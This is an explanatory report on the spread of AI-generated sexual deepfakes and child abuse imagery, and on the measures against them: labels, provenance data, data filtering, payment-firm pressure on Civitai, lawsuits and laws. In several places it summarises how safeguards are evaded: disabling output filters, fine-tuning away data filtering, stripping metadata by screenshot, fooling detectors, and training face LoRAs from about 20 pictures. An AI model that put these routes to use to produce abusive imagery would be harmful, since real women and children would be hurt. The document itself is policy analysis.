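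| Platform | AI content labelled, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. An Instagram user who assumed that unlabeled pictures were real would have been wrong about 90 of these 105 images.

One cause is that companies use different kinds of metadata. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news media standards body IPTC, reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own generator but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't, apparently because they don't read the field in which Meta records that an image is AI-made. Indicator found that Meta, which helps to run the group behind C2PA, didn't seem to add C2PA records to images from its meta.ai site. The companies could fix much of this by agreeing to write and read the same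 metadata.

The test was also fairly easy, because all three generators came from large companies that have promised to mark their output. People who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no marks, or take a screenshot, which discards the metadata. Invisible watermarks are harder to remove, but a platform needs the right detector to read them.

In a sample of what users see, AI Forensics found labels on about half of the TikTok search results that contained AI imagery. On Instagram, it found labels on three of only 13 such posts (23%). Some of the TikTok labels were easy to miss because users had disclosed the use of AI in a long list of hashtags.

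Viewers who want to check an unlabelled picture themselves may get little help. In August 2026, Indicator looked for AI detectors from 13 companies, found six and fooled five of them.

### What provenance data can do for a victim

A label is most useful when the harm depends on people believing the image or video. A voter who sees "AI-generated" on a video of an official destroying ballots has a reason to doubt it. People can still share the video, but the label may change what they think it proves.

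Provenance data can also help trace an image to its source. A watermark may show a victim or the police which company's generator made the image, and the company may then be able to find the account in its records. The companies that reported files to NCMEC had labelled only a small fraction of the AI-made ones, so better provenance data could spare investigators some of the work of finding out how someone made an image. Even an image marked as AI-made may involve a child in danger, since a person can use AI to alter a photo of a real victim.

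The label helps much less when the image is sexual. Everyone who saw the Grok pictures in January could tell that they were AI-made, because Grok's own account had posted them, but the women in them still wanted them removed. A platform that can read the data could use it to flag likely deepfakes for moderators to check first, but the moderators would still have to find out whether the person shown had agreed.

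### Private messages and unwilling sites

A platform's moderation covers images from every generator, unlike a model refusal or a provider's filter. If someone makes a deepfake with an open-weight model and posts it on Instagram, Meta can still remove it and block further copies.

But Meta can act only on what it can see. Indicator notes that many intimate deepfakes circulate in private groups, often in disappearing messages, where victims can't find them to report. If the chat is end-to-end encrypted, the company can't view the pictures on its servers either. It could run hash matching on users' phones before pictures are sent, but many privacy advocates object to software that scans private messages. Group members can still report a picture, so the classmate may depend on another pupil to report it.

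The operators of other sites can see the images but don't want to remove them. The sexual deepfake forum MrDeepfakes shut down in 2025, about a week after it became clear that the TAKE IT DOWN Act would pass. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined three other forums after these events. It compared their sections for sexual deepfakes with those for other pornography, to separate the effect of the events from general changes in traffic. On all three forums, people shared and requested more deepfakes than the comparison predicted. Some of the forums also gained new contributors.

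The most likely explanation is that MrDeepfakes users moved elsewhere, though the study can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the publicity around the new law. It also covers a period before platforms had to remove images within 48 hours, so it doesn't show whether that rule works. The total number of deepfakes may still have fallen if the three forums gained less than MrDeepfakes lost. The closure would have removed one copy of a woman's picture from MrDeepfakes, but she would still have had to search the other forums for more.

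## What stops image generators that have no safeguards?

Nobody can block a request to a model that runs on the user's own computer, and nudify apps are built to accept requests that other companies refuse. The remaining options are to make these tools less capable, harder to find or harder to pay for. In 2025, pressure from payment firms led Civitai to delete at least 50,000 models of real people, and a reporter later found about a tenth as many copies on another host. This is the clearest sign that an intervention removed more models than it pushed to other sites, though the figures don't show how many images people made with them. Nobody has measured whether people made fewer images after most of the other closures, lawsuits and bans.

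### Why the usual layers disappear

When people use ChatGPT, the refusals, filters and account checks run on OpenAI's servers. An open-weight model runs on the user's own computer, so its developer can't see the prompts, ban the user or send a report to NCMEC. Some developers include an output filter, as Stability AI did with the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, but users can switch the filter off.

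*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined 23,947 models hosted on eight sites and advertised for purposes that at least one of those sites prohibits or restricts, such as sexual images or copies of protected characters. Of the 1,141 that were complete models, only 45 included the standard safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it.

The other 22,806 were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that let an existing model generate something new, such as one person's face. Making one can take about 15 minutes on a consumer computer and as few as 20 pictures (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, *Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025), which is fewer than many teenagers have posted of themselves.

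The operator of a nudify app has servers and often user accounts, so it could refuse requests or ban people. It doesn't, because it sells fake nudes. But it depends on suppliers, any of which can withdraw, so a nudify app is easier to shut down than a downloaded model. The pupil would probably use a nudify app, because it requires no technical skill.

Some companies run downloadable models on their own servers for a fee. Wang and colleagues found that one of them, Runware, offered 3,928 of the models in their study. Such a company can add its own filters because every request passes through its servers, but the study doesn't report whether Runware does.

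### How much abuse comes from these tools?

No one has counted abusive images by the type of tool that made them. NCMEC's figures don't separate downloaded models from other generators. Downloaded models also don't send reports to NCMEC, so it usually learns of images made with them only if they turn up on a service that reports them.

The best evidence on child abuse images comes from the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), which calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders. IWF analysts found 202 models on offer on one dark web forum in December 2025, including some that reproduce the faces of known victims. Some forums ban members who try to use cloud services such as Grok's, because they fear that the company could trace them. Bans and police reports seem to keep some offenders away from mainstream generators, but these offenders then use tools where nobody reports them.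 Others are less careful, and in January dark web users said they had made some of their pictures with Grok.

The IWF is finding more of this material every year. It found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, a monthly rate 2.8 times that of 2025. That count excludes videos, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). The IWF found 3,443 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and put 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that such totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, but also that many more open video models became available in 2025.

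More children are also reporting fakes of themselves. In the first half of 2026, a British service for under-18s received 420 reports of sexual images that the children believed someone had faked or altered, according to InternetUA. It had received 397 in all of 2025. These images could have come from any kind of tool.

For images of adults, the best count is of the models that can generate them. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads in total by the end of 2024. Of the roughly 2,100 models of real people they examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. One person labeled a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

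Some people presumably used these models for harmless pictures, or never used them. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave the models' makers a reason to avoid such tags.

Nudify sites attract large audiences too. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by the research firm Graphika of more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. In July 2025, Indicator reported that 85 sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and might together earn up to $36 million a year. The two counts cover different sites, so the lower figure doesn't mean that traffic fell. Many visitors may have left without making a picture.

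### What filtering the training data can do

Data filtering is the one safeguard that a user can't simply switch off, because it affects what the model learns to draw.

Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on largely unfiltered web images, then filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each version on Civitai that were tagged as adult ("NSFW").

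| Version | Adult content in the training data | Adult variants on Civitai | Adult variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 |

Version 2 had 99.5% fewer adult variants than version 1, but the ratios imply that it also had far fewer other variants, about 930 compared with roughly 76,000. Relative to other variants, adult ones fell by about 60%, which is a more cautious estimate of the filter's effect.

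The filter may have made version 2 unpopular. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said that people had abandoned it "because it can not generate any NSFW content". They could keep using version 1, so the total number of sexual images may not have fallen. Stability AI then appears to have resumed training on adult content for SDXL in July 2023, and users again published thousands of adult variants. A developer that filters its data carefully may therefore lose users to one that doesn't, or to its own earlier models. Many of these variants were probably for lawful pornography, so the counts are only a rough guide to abuse.

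Weak filtering may achieve very little. Alibaba, which makes the Wan video models, devotes one sentence of its technical report to filtering out inappropriate content. Kamachee and colleagues compared variants of ten families of open video models on Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models. Wan accounted for 62% of the adult variants and 41% of the others. Alibaba didn't respond when the researchers asked how it had filtered the data.

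Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of pictures, can also undo good data filtering. With enough of it, a model can learn what its developer left out of the training data. This takes more effort than using a model that already has the ability, but only one person has to do it, because everyone else can download the result. Data filtering therefore works best if hosts also remove the retrained versions.

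Developers can also try to remove an ability after training, which researchers call unlearning. In one experiment that Kamachee and colleagues cite, a model resisted up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images while still learning from harmless ones. Most current methods are easier to undo. None of the ten developers of open video models reported using unlearning, or testing what their model could produce after someone retrained it.

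A model may still be able to generate child abuse images even if its developer removes illegal pictures from the training data. The IWF explains that a model that has learned the concepts of a child and of sexual activity can combine them. To prevent this, the developer might have to leave one of these concepts out of the training data, which would also rule out some lawful uses, such as adult art or family pictures.

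Filtering training data can't fix models that people have already downloaded. In December 2023, a researcher reported CSAM in LAION-5B, which was used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. The dataset's maintainers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the old one.

### Civitai and the payment firms

Hosts can remove models built for abuse, but for years Civitai's rule had a large gap. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the rule prohibited sexual images of real people on Civitai's own site, but not models that could produce such images on a user's computer.

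Civitai users could also pay others to make what they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 paid requests on the site from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 sought depictions of real people, disproportionately famous women, and some asked for explicit images despite the site's rules.

In April 2025, payment firms forced Civitai to ban some extreme sexual content, stop users from earning money with depictions of real people and make these depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor in May, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports.

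The same month, Civitai banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* says that the company also cited new laws in the US and Europe. (Ding and colleagues date this ban to April, when Civitai had introduced only the milder restrictions.)

University of Zurich researchers found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The payment firms had leverage because Civitai needed the income. The models' makers had much less money at stake, at least on the site, where Hawkins and colleagues counted about $1,500 in tips for all the "Celebrity" models combined.

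The ban also removed models with legitimate uses. Two of the removed models that users later saved depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might reasonably want to mock. Users may be able to appeal to the host about its decision, but they have no obvious way to challenge the payment firm behind it.

### Where the banned models went

Many users moved their models to a rival host, Tensor.Art. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July, also because of payment firms. Other users organised on the chat service Discord to save models from Civitai. In July, 404 Media found that more than 5,000 copies had ended up on Hugging Face, with uninformative names such as "Test model".

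If those were the only copies, the ban would have made about nine in ten of the deleted models unavailable, but the true share must be lower because some people kept copies on their own computers or other sites. They probably saved the most popular models first, so the ban reduced the number of available models more than it reduced their use. It should have helped less famous women most, since fewer people would have saved models of them.

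A later count also suggests a large fall. In data up to May 2026, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models of real people on eight hosts, compared with the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai alone. But Wang's team searched with a fixed list of keywords, so they would have missed models with disguised names and many that didn't advertise a prohibited use.

Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic about the rules Civitai tightened in April 2025. The day after the change, a large batch of prohibited models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. The researchers call this a mass migration, but the archive copies all its entries from other hosts, so a single bulk import could explain the jump. The makers of these models hardly left Civitai, where the number of new prohibited models went from 451 in April to 446 in May. Most of these models don't depict real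 people, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of the ban that followed in May.

Wang and colleagues found 997 models still available in the archive after Civitai had removed them. Many of the files were hosted on Hugging Face, where just 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 files that the study traced.

Hugging Face could probably find many of these copies. 404 Media located the 5,000 models partly through the fingerprints of the deleted files, and a host could check uploads against the same list. The check would catch exact copies but miss altered ones, because these fingerprints change completely when someone alters the file, unlike the perceptual hashes that platforms use for photographs. Hugging Face didn't respond to 404 Media's questions. Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

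### Lawsuits, advertisements and app stores

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, his office said ten were offline or no longer accessible in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. A site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else. A month later, Indicator found 85 nudify sites operating. Nobody seems to have tracked where the visitors to the ten sites went.

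In June 2025, Meta sued the company behind CrushAI, a group of nudify apps, to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The researcher Alexios Mantzarlis had counted more than 8,000 CrushAI ads in the first two weeks of January and found that about 90% of CrushAI's visitors came from Meta's services. Losing the ads should have cut CrushAI's traffic sharply, but no published figures confirm this. Meta had accepted those ads, so better checks on advertisers might have achieved more than the lawsuit.

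Evidence from Reddit suggests that promotion of nudify apps depends heavily on rewards. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracked mentions of these apps by users who promoted them. Mentions of the leading app fell suddenly in October 2025, when the company behind it gave itself the right to cancel rewards and remove users' credits. Most later mentions were complaints about lost credits. The study didn't measure how many images people made with the app. Reddit could try to cause a similar drop in mentions by blocking the referral codes that earn such rewards.

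App stores have acted mainly when outsiders gave them a list of apps. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress people in photos. Both stores had rules against such apps but had failed to enforce them. Apple then removed 28 of the apps and Google suspended others.

Together the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, but some also had harmless functions, so most of those downloads may have been unrelated to undressing anyone. Removing an app from a store doesn't delete it from phones, and nobody has measured whether its users stopped or switched to a website. They could also have switched to the Grok app, which stayed in both stores that month.

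Payment firms could put more pressure on nudify sites, as they did on Civitai. In 2025, 47 US state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others, asking them to find and cut off sellers of sexual deepfakes, according to Ding and colleagues. Sellers can ask for cryptocurrency instead, but that would probably put off many casual customers, including the pupil. There are no figures on how many sellers lost their accounts after the letter.

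### The closure of MrDeepfakes

At its peak in 2023, MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 videos depicting 3,800 people, according to Conger and colleagues. The site closed in May 2025. According to a notice on the site, a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and data had been lost. If the notice was accurate, one provider's withdrawal was enough to take down the whole collection.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found unexpected growth on three other forums, so many users evidently carried on elsewhere. Whether the total across all sites rose or fell is unknown.

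The effect of a closure is hard to measure, partly because researchers can count only the activity they can see. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that 4chan's public nudification threads linked to less visible places. If a closure drives people into private groups, public activity will fall even if they make as many images as before.

### Does closing one service help if others stay open?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that even small obstacles deter many people. They cite research on film and music piracy which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find the pirated copies. They think the same should apply to sexual deepfakes, since many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill.

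The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a free film can pay for one, but there is no lawful substitute for a sexual image of a classmate. That may lead some people to give up and others to search harder. The argument is still convincing for the pupil, who may have acted on impulse and would have to find another app and perhaps a way to pay for it. It is much less convincing for forum members who train their own models and share them with one another.

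### Bans on the tools themselves

Most laws on sexual deepfakes punish people who make or share the images. The UK and the EU now also ban some of the tools.

In the UK, it is illegal to adapt an AI model to make CSAM or to distribute such a model, and developing one is punishable by up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA. In December 2025, the government also promised to ban tools that undress adults in images, but it is less clear whether that wider ban is in force yet.

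The EU's ban on nudification tools has applied only since the start of December 2026, so it is too early to expect results. A separate proposal would make it a crime to create, possess or distribute models designed to make CSAM. EU lawmakers were still negotiating it in March, according to the IWF, and in October the IWF was still urging the EU to act. The IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* calls for the law to also cover instructions for making CSAM.

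The US had no federal law against CSAM generators as of March. A federal court has ruled that the Constitution may protect the purely private possession of AI-made CSAM, though not its production. Some states have gone further. Since April 2025, Arkansas has let its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the developer hadn't taken reasonable precautions.

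The Arkansas approach could reach developers who release a general-purpose model without filtering its data. A ban on tools designed for abuse may not reach them, because their models have many other uses and are often retrained by somebody else. Such a ban is most useful against businesses that openly sell nudification, since they need customers to find them. An offender who has a model on his own computer does not need customers, and the police may discover the model only if they seize the computer for another reason.
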